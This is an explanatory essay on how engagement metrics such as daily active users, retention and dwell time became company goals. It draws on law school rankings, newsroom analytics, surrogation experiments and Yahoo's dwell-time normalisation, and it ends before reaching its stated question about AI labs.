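# How engagement metrics became company objectives, and what that predicts for AI labs

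## What engagement metrics measure and where they came from

An engagement metric is a count of how often, how long or how actively people use a product. Technology companies began keeping these counts because people who like a product tend to come back to it, so returning users are easily collected evidence that the product is good. Facebook, YouTube and many smaller firms then made raising the counts their objective. The change is puzzling, because people who worked with these numbers knew they were stand-ins for quality, and some of them published the ways in which the numbers could mislead. AI developers such as OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic now watch similar counts, including returning users, revenue and the amount of text their models process. What happened at the older companies is useful evidence of where that may lead.

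### The common counts

Daily active users (DAU) is the number of distinct people who used a product at least once on a given day. Weekly and monthly active users (WAU and MAU) are the same count over a week or a month. The company decides what counts as use, and opening an app by accident may be enough.

Dividing daily active users (DAU) by monthly active users (MAU) gives a rough measure of habit. A month's daily counts include each person once for every day of use, so average DAU divided by MAU is the share of days on which the average monthly user was active. According to company figures collected in Chen's *Has Facebook's DAU/MAU always been ~50%?*, Facebook averaged 526 million daily users in March 2012 and had 901 million monthly users at the end of that month. The ratio was 58 per cent, which means the average monthly user was active on about 18 of the 31 days.

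Nir Eyal, who wrote about how start-ups could form habits in their users, argued on his blog Nir and Far that a founder who could focus on only one metric should choose this ratio. Chen was more cautious, and thought Facebook's ratio had always been high because people communicate with their friends every day, whereas hardly anyone needs a shop every day. A high ratio may therefore reflect the kind of product more than its quality.

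Retention is the share of a group of new users who are still active after a given time. A retention curve plots that share against days since sign-up. The curve falls at first, and growth specialists look for whether it then levels off, which means that some people have kept using the product, or falls towards zero, which means that new sign-ups only replace the people who leave. Retention figures depend heavily on the definition used. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, prefers a strict one, the share of the group that opened the app on exactly the seventh day. A looser definition counts any visit in the first seven days, so a score of 50 per cent could mean that half the group came back on day one and nobody came back afterwards, or that a different group of about 7 per cent came back each day.

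Other metrics measure time. Dwell time is how long a person stays on an item, such as a page opened from search results, before leaving it. Watch time is the total time people spend playing videos, rather than the number they start. Both are easy to log but hard to interpret, since someone who spends six minutes on a page may be absorbed in it or unable to find the answer.

These counts can diverge widely. Suppose the designers of an app that gives home-repair instructions change its layout. In the week before the change, 1,000 people use the app on two days each, for ten minutes a day. In the week after, 800 people use it on three days each, for fifteen minutes a day.

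| | Week before | Week after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly active users | 1,000 | 800 | down 20% |
| Average daily active users | 286 | 343 | up 20% |
| Average DAU/WAU | 29% | 43% | up by half |
| Total hours of use | 333 | 600 | up 80% |

The team could accurately report a bad week based on weekly users or an excellent one based on hours. None of the rows shows whether the instructions got better. People may have liked the new layout and taken on bigger repairs, or they may have been unable to find the page on dripping taps, so that 200 of them gave up and the rest kept coming back to look.

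### What a company can do with a number

A company can use an engagement metric in four ways. It can report the metric to managers on a dashboard or to investors in a filing. It can set a target for a team to reach by a certain date. It can pay or promote people according to the metric. It can also use the metric as a training signal, so that a program that chooses the next video or writes the next reply learns to favor whatever raised the metric in the past. Reporting a metric may change nothing, while training on it can change a product in ways no employee chose. Evidence that a company used a metric in one of these ways is not evidence that it used it in the others.

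Changing what a company pays for can quickly change behaviour. In *Lecture 6*, a talk on growth at Stanford in October 2014, Schultz, then at Facebook, described a change eBay made in 2004. The company had been paying affiliates, outside marketers who sent it traffic, for each person who registered and confirmed an account. It switched to paying only for those who also bid on, bought or listed something. Marketers who had sent people searching for a trampoline to a registration form now sent them to a page of trampolines. By Schultz's recollection, registrations from affiliates fell by about 20 per cent overnight, while the number of new users who did something on the site fell by only about 5 per cent and then grew much faster than before.

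### Ratings, time on device and eyeballs

Companies were measuring attention in order to sell it long before the web. American radio stations in the 1930s broadcast their programmes for free and sold time to advertisers, who wanted to know how many people were listening. Survey firms telephoned homes to find out, and A. C. Nielsen's company later attached meters to the sets in a sample of households. Networks used the resulting ratings to price advertising and decide which programmes to cancel. The meters recorded when a set was on and which station it was receiving, but not whether anyone enjoyed the programme.

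The slot-machine industry had a metric closer to watch time, called "time on device". *Addiction by Design*, by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas to describe how machine gambling puts players into a trancelike state that they call the "machine zone". Game algorithms, machine ergonomics, casino architecture and the systems for tracking players and supplying cash were all designed to maximize time on device. In Schüll's account, gamblers wanted to lose themselves and the industry wanted profit. Long sessions served both, so time on device could look like a measure of satisfaction as well as income. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an attorney in a California trial accused Meta and Google of designing their apps to behave like "digital casinos", a comparison that Schüll's research supports. The similarity alone does not show that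 web companies took their metrics from casinos, because any business that sells advertising has its own reason to measure time spent.

Early websites counted page views. In the late 1990s internet firms had few profits for investors to judge them by, so many investors looked at the number of visitors, or "eyeballs", instead. *The Eyeballs Have It* (2000), by Brett Trueman, Franco Wong and Xiao-Jun Zhang, found no significant positive relation between the firms' net income and their share prices, but found that visitors and page views helped explain those prices. After the crash, growth specialists dismissed such totals as "vanity metrics". Active-user counts were partly a correction, because a person who registers once and never returns drops out of monthly active users (MAU) after a month.

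### Growth teams and the north star

Sean Ellis, the first marketer at the file-sharing company Dropbox, coined the job title "growth hacker" in 2010. His Startup Marketing post, *Where are all the growth hackers*, defined it as "a person whose true north is growth", someone who judges every piece of work by its effect on growth. Chen's *Growth Hacker is the new VP Marketing* (2012) spread the term. It described engineers taking over the marketing department and using page-load times and sign-in buttons as marketing tools. Ellis later told Risman, in the interview *Sean Ellis on charting a path toward sustainable growth*, that he thought nobody would have noticed the phrase without Chen.

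Growth work moved from individual hackers to whole departments. The ride-hailing company Uber set up a growth team in 2013 that had more than 500 people at its peak. In *How to build a growth team*, Chen, who worked at Uber, defined the discipline as applying the scientific method to a company's performance indicators. He also warned new recruits that colleagues would object to a proposed change because they would never want it themselves, and that such changes often raised the metric anyway.

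Schultz told his Stanford audience that a single number helps a company coordinate its employees. Once a company has more than one person, he said, its leader cannot control what everyone does, so employees need to know which number matters when the leader is absent. He called that number a North Star, and his examples were monthly active users at Facebook, messages sent at WhatsApp and nights booked at Airbnb.

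Around the end of that year, Croak and Frechette used the full phrase in *North Star Metric* and referred readers to Schultz's talk. They defined the metric as the number of people getting "authentic value" from a product. They rejected DAU and MAU because people may not get value at the moment they act. For their own product, a tool that checks code style, they counted the teams whose code it checked each week.

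Businesses that depend on advertising did not keep that scruple. Ellis himself told Risman that daily active users were "an easier proxy for value" in Facebook's case. a16z's *North Star Metrics* surveyed more than 40 companies. Their chosen metrics included revenue, paying customers and transactions, but every company that sold advertising against web traffic had chosen an engagement count. Some firms avoided revenue as a goal partly because employees found it uninspiring. The survey explained that people join a company for its mission, and that a metric one step away from money lets them assume they are delivering value. The *North Star Playbook*, from the analytics vendor Amplitude, taught companies to decide which "game" they were playing. In the "attention game", more time spent means more satisfaction by definition. That assumption would count the 267 extra hours in the household-repair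 example as success without further inquiry.

It is harder to establish how many firms followed this advice. Madhavan (2019), in *Introducing The North Star Playbook*, reported more than 100,000 views of Amplitude's earlier guides to retention and engagement, but Amplitude had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold software for measuring both.

### Tests and quarterly goals

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between them can be attributed to the change. Companies value these tests because ordinary usage data can mislead. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who saw more crashes were less likely to cancel. This happened because heavy users see more crashes and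 are also less likely to cancel.

Employees also learned from tests to distrust their own judgement. In 2012 someone at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested longer headlines for advertisements. Colleagues gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before a developer tried it. Revenue rose by 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) tell the story in *Introduction and Motivation* to show how badly people predict what will work, and add that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve.

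A company has to wait for a test to finish before acting on it, which limits what the test can measure. Kohavi, Tang and Xu advise companies to agree on a metric that they can measure in one or two weeks, that is sensitive enough to show a difference, and that predicts the company's long-term goals. One of their examples is active days per user. Profit is unsuitable because a company can raise its prices, earn more for two weeks and lose customers later. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that the number of searches is unsuitable for a search engine because worse results make people search again. Sensitivity also limits the choice, since a two-week test with 100,000 users might detect a 1 per cent change in one metric but only changes of at least 3 per cent in another.

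Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year. At that pace, experimenters can't wait two years to learn whether a change left users better informed or wishing they had spent the time elsewhere. Engagement counts are among the measures best suited to this work because servers log them automatically and they change within days. Experimenters usually assume that these counts are connected to longer-term outcomes. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues say a central difficulty of the method is that a short-term change in a metric may not predict the lasting effect.

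Companies use objectives and key results (OKRs) to build such numbers into their plans. Andy Grove used the system at Intel, and the investor John Doerr brought it to Google around 2000. An objective states an ambition, and key results are the measurable steps towards it, which teams grade from 0 to 1. Google's *Set goals with OKRs* recommends goals hard enough that a typical grade is 0.6 or 0.7. The company's internal advice, reprinted in What Matters' *Google's OKR Playbook*, rejects "Improve sign-ups" as a key result and approves "Improve daily sign-ups by 25 percent by May 1." This rule favours whatever teams can already count, but the same advice recognises the weakness of proxies and asks teams to check whether they could score full marks on every key result and still miss the point of the objective.

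Officially, these targets do not set anyone's pay. Google tells managers that OKRs are not the same as performance evaluation, though they can summarise what a person has contributed. In Microsoft's *Understanding OKRs vs Performance*, pay depends on separate individual goals, which team OKRs may inform. But the separation seems weak. *Measuring Metrics* (2016), a paper on choosing metrics for experiments, reports that teams' performance goals are commonly based on their contribution to a key metric, and a manager deciding on a promotion will probably remember which team met its target.

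### Goodhart, Campbell and what they left out

Two scholars described the danger of using measures as targets in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was writing about monetary policy, where relationships between money and the rest of the economy had seemed reliable until officials tried to use them to set policy. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing in 1976 about the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was school test scores. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the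 anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Goodhart's point is that a measure can become less informative once people try to raise it. Hours spent in the repair app may track its usefulness until someone tries to increase them. Campbell adds that targeting a measure can also damage the thing being measured. Designers who need more hours, for example, have a reason to make repairs take longer.

Neither law explains why an organisation would keep a measure after discovering its faults, and growth specialists discovered them early. Balfour's *Don't Let Your North Star Metric Deceive You* describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest combined saving an item and clicking on it into one count of weekly users. A test could then raise the total by increasing clicks while reducing saves, and the team might not notice. No team wanted to spend time finding new content, either, when old content reliably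 drew clicks. a16z's survey also warned that focusing on one number for a long time encourages short-term thinking and can harm users' experience. Most of the companies surveyed still kept a single number because it was the surest way to get everyone working toward the same goal.

About a quarter of the companies in the survey had recently replaced their metrics or were about to. Netflix once tracked the share of DVDs that arrived the next day, then the share of members who streamed at least 15 minutes in a month, and later the median hours viewed per month, but that last switch only replaced one count of viewing with another. People who had published the objections themselves kept using such measures, so ignorance cannot explain why the measures persisted. A better explanation has to include how a measure affects the people who work under it. They change their behaviour because they are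 being measured (reactivity) and may come to treat the measure as the strategy itself (surrogation).

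## Law schools and newsrooms: how a measure becomes a goal

A proxy is entrenched when dropping it would do serious harm even to people who know its faults. Researchers have studied this most closely in American law schools and online newsrooms. Law deans had no app to optimise, and most disliked the rankings from the start. If they still came to manage their schools by them, the reasons are probably not unique to technology companies.

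### The ranking that deans disliked

The magazine U.S. News & World Report first ranked American law schools in 1987 and has ranked them every year since 1990. For most of that time, 40 per cent of a school's score came from its reputation, which the magazine measured by asking legal academics, lawyers and judges to rate schools from 1 to 5. Roughly another quarter came from selectivity, mainly new students' median undergraduate grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores. The rest came from measures such as graduates' employment, bar examination results and spending per student.

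The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how this ranking affected law schools. Their 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students, and on their own observation of law schools. Interviews alone could mislead, since a dean may blame the ranking for a bad year that had other causes. Sauder and Ryon Lancaster therefore also analysed admissions data, and found that a school's rank affected both applicants' decisions and schools' admissions decisions.

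*Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) reports that the annual rankings could bring "champagne and bonuses" or emergency meetings and fears of dismissal. Most educators criticised the method and resented its influence, but they could not ignore how a change in rank affected applications, alumni's opinion of the school and employers' interest in its graduates.

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Espeland and Sauder explained the schools' behaviour by two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people act on it. For example, U.S. News might rank one school fortieth and a very similar school forty-eighth because of a difference in score too small to mean anything. Strong applicants then prefer the higher-ranked school, so its median LSAT score rises, and employers who have read the same list recruit there first. After a few years, that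 school really does have better students and better job results.

The reputation survey added to this effect. The academics who filled it in had to rate well over a hundred schools and knew only a few firsthand, so last year's ranking was an obvious source of information about the rest. Some universities also used the rankings to decide how much money to give their law schools. Schools that spent money on what U.S. News counted came to resemble the magazine's idea of a good law school.

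The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale. Espeland and Mitchell Stevens set out the idea in 1998 in *Commensuration as a Social Process*. One law school may train public defenders for rural counties while another supplies corporate firms in New York. Once both have a score out of 100, their different purposes are reduced to a difference in score, and if the rural school scores lower, it looks like a worse version of the New York one. Commensuration also makes each school's position depend on every other school's, so a school can improve in all respects and still fall in the rankings if its rivals improve faster.

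People sometimes refuse to have their affairs measured on a common scale. Espeland had studied the Yavapai, a Native American people in Arizona, who objected when federal planners tried to put a value on land that a proposed dam would flood. To the Yavapai, anyone who put a price on the land misunderstood what it was. A law school had less room to refuse, because the magazine did the calculations and its readers acted on the results.

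### Money, admissions and staff

Law schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, because of how medians work. If a school wants a median LSAT score of 165, an applicant with 164 hurts it as much as one with 150, and an applicant with 166 helps as much as one with a perfect 180. An admissions officer who liked the applicant with 164 had to find someone above 165 to offset that score, and usually attracted them with a scholarship.

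Some schools found less expensive ways to improve the LSAT scores that U.S. News counted. For years the magazine counted only full-time students, so a school could offer weaker applicants a place in its part-time programme without hurting its ranking. The magazine began counting part-time students in 2009. A school could also shrink its first-year class and fill the empty seats a year later with transfer students, whose LSAT scores the formula left out.

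The ranking also changed people's work. Careers staff told Espeland and Sauder that they spent hours tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs, when they could have been helping students find them. Schools mailed expensive brochures to academics elsewhere, hoping to raise their own reputation scores. They had the same reason to do these things whether their deans admired the ranking or thought it absurd.

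The University of Illinois's law school manipulated its figures more than most schools did. In 2005 The New York Times reported that the school had told U.S. News it spent $8.78 million on online legal research. That figure was an estimate of the databases' market value, and the school had paid only a small fraction of it. In 2012 the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, fined the school $250,000 for publishing false grades and test scores over several years. The first case exploited a loose definition and the second was falsification, but both made the school look better on paper without changing its teaching.

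In a 2006 article, Sauder and Espeland compared law school rankings with business school rankings. Law schools had one list that everybody read, while several publications ranked business schools by different methods. A business school that did badly in one list could usually point to another, so its dean had some freedom to decide which criticisms to take seriously. The comparison is loose, because the schools differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a measure's power depends partly on having no competitors.

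### What happened when Yale left

On 16 November 2022 Yale Law School, which had been first in every annual ranking since 1990, announced that it would stop giving data to U.S. News. Its dean, Heather Gerken, called the rankings "profoundly flawed". She objected that the formula gave schools little credit for graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships, and that it rewarded schools for spending scholarship money on students with high test scores. Harvard withdrew the same day and Berkeley the next. More than 40 schools eventually followed.

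U.S. News ranked the schools anyway, rebuilding its formula around the admissions, employment and bar exam figures that the ABA requires accredited schools to publish. Reputation fell from 40 to 25 per cent of the score, and grades and test scores together fell from about 20 to 9 per cent. Employment and bar results rose to 58 per cent. The magazine also began giving full credit for the fellowships that Gerken had complained about. In the new list, published in May 2023, Yale tied with Stanford for first place.

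Because of the boycott, a school now gains less in the ranking by paying for a high median, and it no longer loses points for funding a graduate's year at a legal-aid office. But U.S. News didn't need the consent of the schools that left to rank them. Applicants still wanted to compare schools, and the magazine could still sell them a comparison. Yale was the school best placed to leave, since hardly anyone thinks it is good only because U.S. News ranks it highly. A school ranked sixtieth that refused to cooperate would have had to convince applicants that it wasn't hiding something.

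### Why outsiders ask for numbers

Applicants trust a magazine's arithmetic over the people who run law schools. The historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that professions adopt strict quantitative rules more often under pressure from outsiders who distrust their judgement than because the rules work well.

His best-known comparison is between French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers. The French engineers, who planned roads, bridges and railways, came from elite schools and enjoyed high standing. They calculated costs and benefits with some sophistication, but they could treat the results as one consideration among several because few people could overrule them. The Corps, which built dams and flood defences, faced much more opposition. Railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies challenged its projects,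 and from 1936 Congress required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. The Corps responded by writing ever more detailed rules for calculating benefits, down to the value of a day's recreation on a reservoir. These rules appealed to anyone who suspected the engineers of doing favours for politicians, because they left less room for discretion.

"Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," Porter wrote. A manager who cancels a project because a metric fell doesn't have to defend her taste, as she would if she cancelled it because she thought it was poor. Critics have to dispute the metric instead. Schultz's case for a North Star metric started from a similar problem of trust inside a company.

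Porter's argument explains why people want a number better than it explains which number they adopt. A ranking based on bar results from the beginning would have served distrustful applicants just as well. The choice seems to depend on which data are easy to collect and who publishes first. The mechanisms Espeland and Sauder described then help keep the chosen number in place.

### The dashboard in the newsroom

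News websites are a closer comparison to technology companies because they sold advertising and could count their readers minute by minute. Stanford News (2018) explained that American news sites could earn more from advertisers as their unique visitors and page views increased. Editors who had once guessed what readers wanted could now see when people arrived at the site and when they left.

The fullest account of how journalists dealt with these figures is *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015). Caitlin Petre, a sociologist, studied Chartbeat, which sold traffic dashboards to newsrooms, and two of its customers: The New York Times and Gawker Media, a blog network that cared intensely about metrics. She told the Columbia Journalism Review that she had combined interviews with observation at all three between 2011 and 2015. Because she studied both the vendor and its customers, she could compare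 what the designers wanted journalists to feel with what journalists did.

Chartbeat's best-known feature was a dial showing how many people were on the site at that moment. The company knew that much of the dashboard's appeal was emotional, according to Petre's summary for Columbia University's Tow Center, the journalism research centre that published her study. Its designers tried to show respect for journalists' judgement, make low traffic less discouraging and give newsrooms occasions to celebrate. They had a commercial reason to do this, because many journalists suspected that metrics would degrade their work, and a newsroom whose staff felt insulted or depressed by the dashboard could cancel its subscription.

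This gave Chartbeat a problem, which Petre described in terms of candy and vegetables. Journalists enjoyed watching some numbers, the candy, but others, the vegetables, might have been better for them. A vendor that offered only vegetables risked losing customers. So the numbers newsrooms saw reflected what journalists would pay to look at as well as what editors needed to know.

### Gawker and the Times

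Gawker Media had begun paying writers bonuses for page views by 2008, and it later made unique visitors its main measure. A screen in the office, known as the Big Board, showed writers and everyone who walked past which stories had the most readers at that moment.

In an article for Nieman Lab, Petre described an experiment by A. J. Daulerio, then editor of the company's main site, gawker.com. Each day Daulerio assigned one writer to attract as many unique visitors as possible, so that the others could spend the day on better stories. He called these assignments "traffic-whoring days". He banned photo galleries and pornographic or racist posts, but the writer could post anything else likely to "make the little Chartbeat meter freak out". Daulerio's suggestions included dancing cats and fights in the bathrooms of Burger King restaurants.

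Daulerio clearly distinguished traffic from good journalism, since he assumed in his plan that they required different people on different days. He still kept the traffic goal and organised the staff around it. An editor can know exactly what a proxy leaves out and still arrange the work to satisfy it if the company judges the site by that number.

The Times used the same vendor but restricted reporters' access to metrics. In her full report for the Tow Center, Petre recounts that editors still brought out selected numbers when these were useful for managing people. Reporters who wanted more had to get it informally, through what she called a "black market" for data. The restriction protected reporters from a running score, but it also meant that an editor could cite a story's readership to justify a decision made on other grounds, and the reporter had no figures with which to reply.

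A dashboard alone did not make traffic the goal. Gawker displayed the figures to everyone and paid people by them, whereas Times reporters learned whether their work was good from prizes, the print edition and a long-established hierarchy of editors. Petre could not vary these conditions one at a time, so her cases do not show which mattered most. According to the Tow Center's summary of her study, she did find that traffic-based rankings can drown out other forms of evaluation and strongly affect journalists' morale. She also concluded that a culture built on metrics can be as hard to change as an old newspaper's habits. Managers who expect traditionalists to resist a new metric may therefore meet similar resistance if they try to drop it ten years later.

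### New York and Paris

Angèle Christin, a sociologist at Stanford, found a more surprising difference between two news sites, one in New York and one in Paris, that had similar editorial aims and software. *Metrics at Work* (Christin, 2020) centers on comparing these sites. For the book, she spent four years doing fieldwork in American and French web newsrooms and interviewed more than a hundred journalists. She followed journalists and editors through their days, listened to their remarks about traffic, read internal emails and ran a statistical analysis of which articles did well, as she explained in LSE's *Web analytics in the workplace*.

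At the New York site, editors made important decisions with the help of metrics, but staff writers mostly ignored them and cared about what other journalists thought of their work. In Paris, editors were uneasy about using traffic figures at all, while writers checked them compulsively. The difference between the writers contradicts the usual picture of the two countries, in which American journalists are the ones obsessed with the market.

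Christin's explanation depends on how journalists in each newsroom interpreted clicks. The New York staff saw them as a commercial signal and left them to the editors responsible for traffic. French journalists have traditionally seen themselves as taking part in public debate, so the Paris writers took a large audience as a sign that an article had mattered to the public. The Paris newsroom also had a looser division of labour, with no editor clearly responsible for traffic, and each writer took the figures as a personal verdict.

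The comparison covers only one newsroom in each country, and another pair might have differed. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a metric spreads through an organisation simply because it brings in money. The metric influenced the Paris writers most because it seemed to measure something they already valued. If Christin is right, when a company chooses a North Star metric that inspires employees more than revenue does, the metric also becomes harder to question, because an employee who doubts it appears to doubt the mission.

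### When people forget that the measure is a measure

Fieldwork can show that people chase a number, but it can seldom show whether they have come to believe in it. Accounting researchers have tried to find out with experiments. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation*. For example, a firm that wants satisfied customers might measure satisfaction with a survey. A manager who surrogates will approve anything that raises the score, even if customers are no happier.

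In two experiments by Choi and colleagues, people paid according to one measure of a strategic goal were more likely to treat that measure as the goal than people paid according to several measures of it. This fits the contrast between law schools and business schools, although the experiments concerned individuals making decisions on paper. Several imperfect measures will sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal itself.

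Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes a later experiment in which Jeremiah Bentley tested whether the effect lasts after the reward ends. Bentley recruited experienced chess players and showed them positions from games, along with the material count for each position. The material count adds up the value of the pieces each side has left and ignores where those pieces stand. The players then bet on which side would win.

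Chess suits this question because the material count can be compared with a much better measure, the score from a chess engine. An engine is a program that analyses positions, and its score reflects both the pieces and their placement. One of Bentley's positions had an engine score of 4.34 and a material count of 4, so the winning side was ahead because it had more pieces. Another had an engine score of 4.36 and a material count of 0, so the advantage came entirely from placement. The leading sides in the two positions were about equally likely to win, so a good player should bet about the same on both. Bentley measured bias towards the material count by subtracting the average bet on positions of the second type from the average bet on positions of the first type.

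The players bet in three rounds of ten positions. They bet for themselves in the first and third rounds, and in the second they bet on behalf of a boss, who divided a bonus among four players. The boss could see the bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the engine scores or the results. Everyone wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only half of the players knew that the boss would read these explanations in the second round.

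Players whose boss could not read their reasons shifted their bets towards the material count in the second round. This was sensible, since the boss had nothing else to judge them by. In the third round there was no boss and the bias cost them money, yet their bets did not return to their first-round levels. Players whose boss did read their reasons bet much the same way in all three rounds.

This result comes from one laboratory session, and some of the lingering bias may be inertia that might have worn off by the next day. But the players were experienced at chess, knew that material is only part of a position, and had bet more sensibly a short time before. Being judged by a crude number for ten positions was enough to change how they assessed the next ten. An employee at a company with quarterly targets may be judged by such a number for years, and colleagues who have done well by it will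 often train the new recruits.

Other experiments are less convincing. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 people recruited online to play the manager of a city water plant. They chose among nine ways of treating the water, which differed in how much money they saved and how much they harmed its quality. Half the participants received a fixed sum and half received a fifth of the savings. The average choice was 4.56 for those paid a fixed sum and 6.98 for those paid a share, on a scale from one to nine where higher numbers stood for stronger surrogation. But those paid a share earned more by choosing larger savings, so they may have understood that the water would be worse and taken the money anyway. Some participants were also told that the city council was rigid and others that it was flexible. This made no significant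 difference, but reading a sentence about an imaginary council is a poor substitute for working in a real organisation for years.

The Wells Fargo case raises the same problem on a much larger scale. The bank measured its customer relationships by the number of products each customer held, and set its branches high sales targets. Between 2002 and 2016, its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorized. Those employees can hardly have believed that a fake account was a relationship. Executives who took the rising totals as a sign of customer loyalty are more likely examples of surrogation, and they had the power to drop the targets.

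People may focus on a number even without a reward. *Making your numbers*, an article by the consultancy Roland Berger about William Tayler's work, reports that later research by Tayler and others found that participants did so once they understood that someone was collecting the number. In a brain-imaging study, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, greater brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation. This is a correlation and provides little evidence about organisations, but it fits the idea that remembering what a number stands for takes effort.

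Using more than one measure reduced the effect, as did letting people explain themselves to whoever judged them. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who had chosen the strategy themselves surrogated less. Discussing the strategy without choosing it did not help, which suggests that companies won't reduce surrogation by consulting their staff about a goal the leadership has already picked.

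These remedies would be awkward for technology companies. A company with a single North Star metric has no conflicting measures to keep people alert. Reading an employee's reasons takes a manager's time, and a firm that runs thousands of A/B tests a year adopted testing partly to avoid arguing over each change. Most employees also join after someone else has chosen the strategy.

### Five ways a proxy becomes entrenched

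The evidence from schools, newsrooms and laboratories supports some explanations of entrenchment much better than others.

| Mechanism | How it makes a proxy costly to drop | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audiences who compare | Applicants, advertisers or investors go on using the number after the organisation has rejected it. | Strong. U.S. News kept ranking the law schools that withdrew from 2022. |
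| Pay and promotion | People lose money or standing when the number falls, and those who rose by it have reason to defend it. | Strong for changes in behaviour. Bentley's experiment supports a lasting change in judgement, but only over one session. The defence of a number by those who rose by it is inference. |
| Tools built around the number | A dashboard keeps one figure in view, while any other figure takes extra work to find. | Moderate. Petre documented the pull of Chartbeat's design, but the Times and Gawker used the same tool differently. |
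| Loss of rival expertise | People stop practising other ways of judging quality, so nothing is ready to take the number's place. | Mostly inference. Petre saw rankings drown out other judgements, but neither she nor Christin measured whether the skills disappeared. |
| Software trained on the number | A program goes on pursuing the old number until engineers find another signal and retrain it. | Inference from how such software works. The law schools and newsrooms in these studies offer no test of it. |

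## Search engines and recommenders: from clicks and ratings to dwell time and retention

Law schools and newsrooms used numbers to manage people, while search engines and recommenders (programs that choose which articles, songs or films to show someone) also used them to train software. Their engineers wanted to check millions of times a day whether people were satisfied, without interrupting them to ask. They started with clicks and ratings, found faults in both, and moved to measures of time.

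### Why a long stay came to mean satisfaction

The idea that reading time reveals interest is older than Google. In 1994, Masahiro Morita and Yoichi Shinoda had eight people read and rate newsgroup articles for six weeks, and found that they spent longer on the articles that interested them. A program could therefore learn something about people's tastes from how long they spent reading.

Fox, Karnawat and colleagues at Microsoft wanted a substitute for asking people whether they were satisfied with their web searches, because asking takes time and money and can change how people search. For *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), they built a browser that logged what people did and also asked them to judge the pages they visited and their searches as a whole. Behaviour was related to stated satisfaction, and the best predictions for a page combined clicks, time spent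 and how the person left it, rather than relying on time alone.

In a study from the year before, however, Diane Kelly and Nicholas Belkin followed seven people's ordinary computer use for fourteen weeks and found no general relation between how long a document stayed on screen and how useful the person thought it was. The relation varied by person and by task.

Many search engineers counted any click as satisfied if the searcher stayed on the page for at least thirty seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) described this rule as a popular way to reduce the noise in click data, but showed how it can misclassify clicks. In one of the paper's examples, someone searching for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult page and left dissatisfied, while someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan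 was satisfied in 19. Kim's team proposed estimating separate distributions of dwell time for different topics and reading levels, so that a system could compare 19 seconds on a recipe page with other visits to easy pages.

By then engineers were already using such behaviour in ranking as well as evaluation. *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, 2006) reported that feeding 12 million user interactions into a popular search engine's ranking process significantly improved the order of the top results in a test on 3,000 queries.

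### Yahoo's *Beyond Clicks*

Yahoo's home page showed each visitor a stream of news, slideshows and videos, chosen by software that had learned mainly from clicks. A click shows that the headline attracted a reader, but not whether they read the article to the end or closed it after four seconds. In 2014 Xing Yi, Liangjie Hong and three colleagues at Yahoo proposed using the time visitors spent on each item instead, in *Beyond Clicks: Dwell Time for Personalization*.

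The Yahoo team first had to measure dwell time, which is hard to do from server logs alone. A browser can report when a page gains or loses the reader's attention, for instance when the reader switches to another tab. A company's servers usually record only the click that opened the page and the next click, so time spent away from the page can be counted as reading. The team used browser records where they had them and worked out how to estimate dwell time from server logs where they did not. Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014) studied the same problem in search in *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction*.

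Raw times were still not comparable. People spend less time on a page on a phone than on a desktop computer, and a slideshow holds them for a different length of time from an article. A system that simply rewarded seconds would learn to favour whichever format was slow to get through. Yi and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each visit with others of its kind, in three steps:

1. For each combination of content type and device, take the logarithm of every dwell time and calculate the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ. The logarithm matters because a few people stay for a very long time, and on a logarithmic scale the times form something close to a bell curve.
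2. For a new visit lasting *t* seconds, calculate *z* = (log *t* − μ) / σ, which is the number of standard deviations by which the visit was longer or shorter than usual for its kind.
3. Convert *z* into the time that would be equally unusual for an article: exp(μ_article + σ_article × *z*).

Suppose a typical visit lasts 60 seconds for an article and 30 seconds for a slideshow on a phone, and that one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling in both cases. A 60-second visit to the slideshow is then one standard deviation above normal, so the system treats it as equivalent to a 120-second visit to an article.

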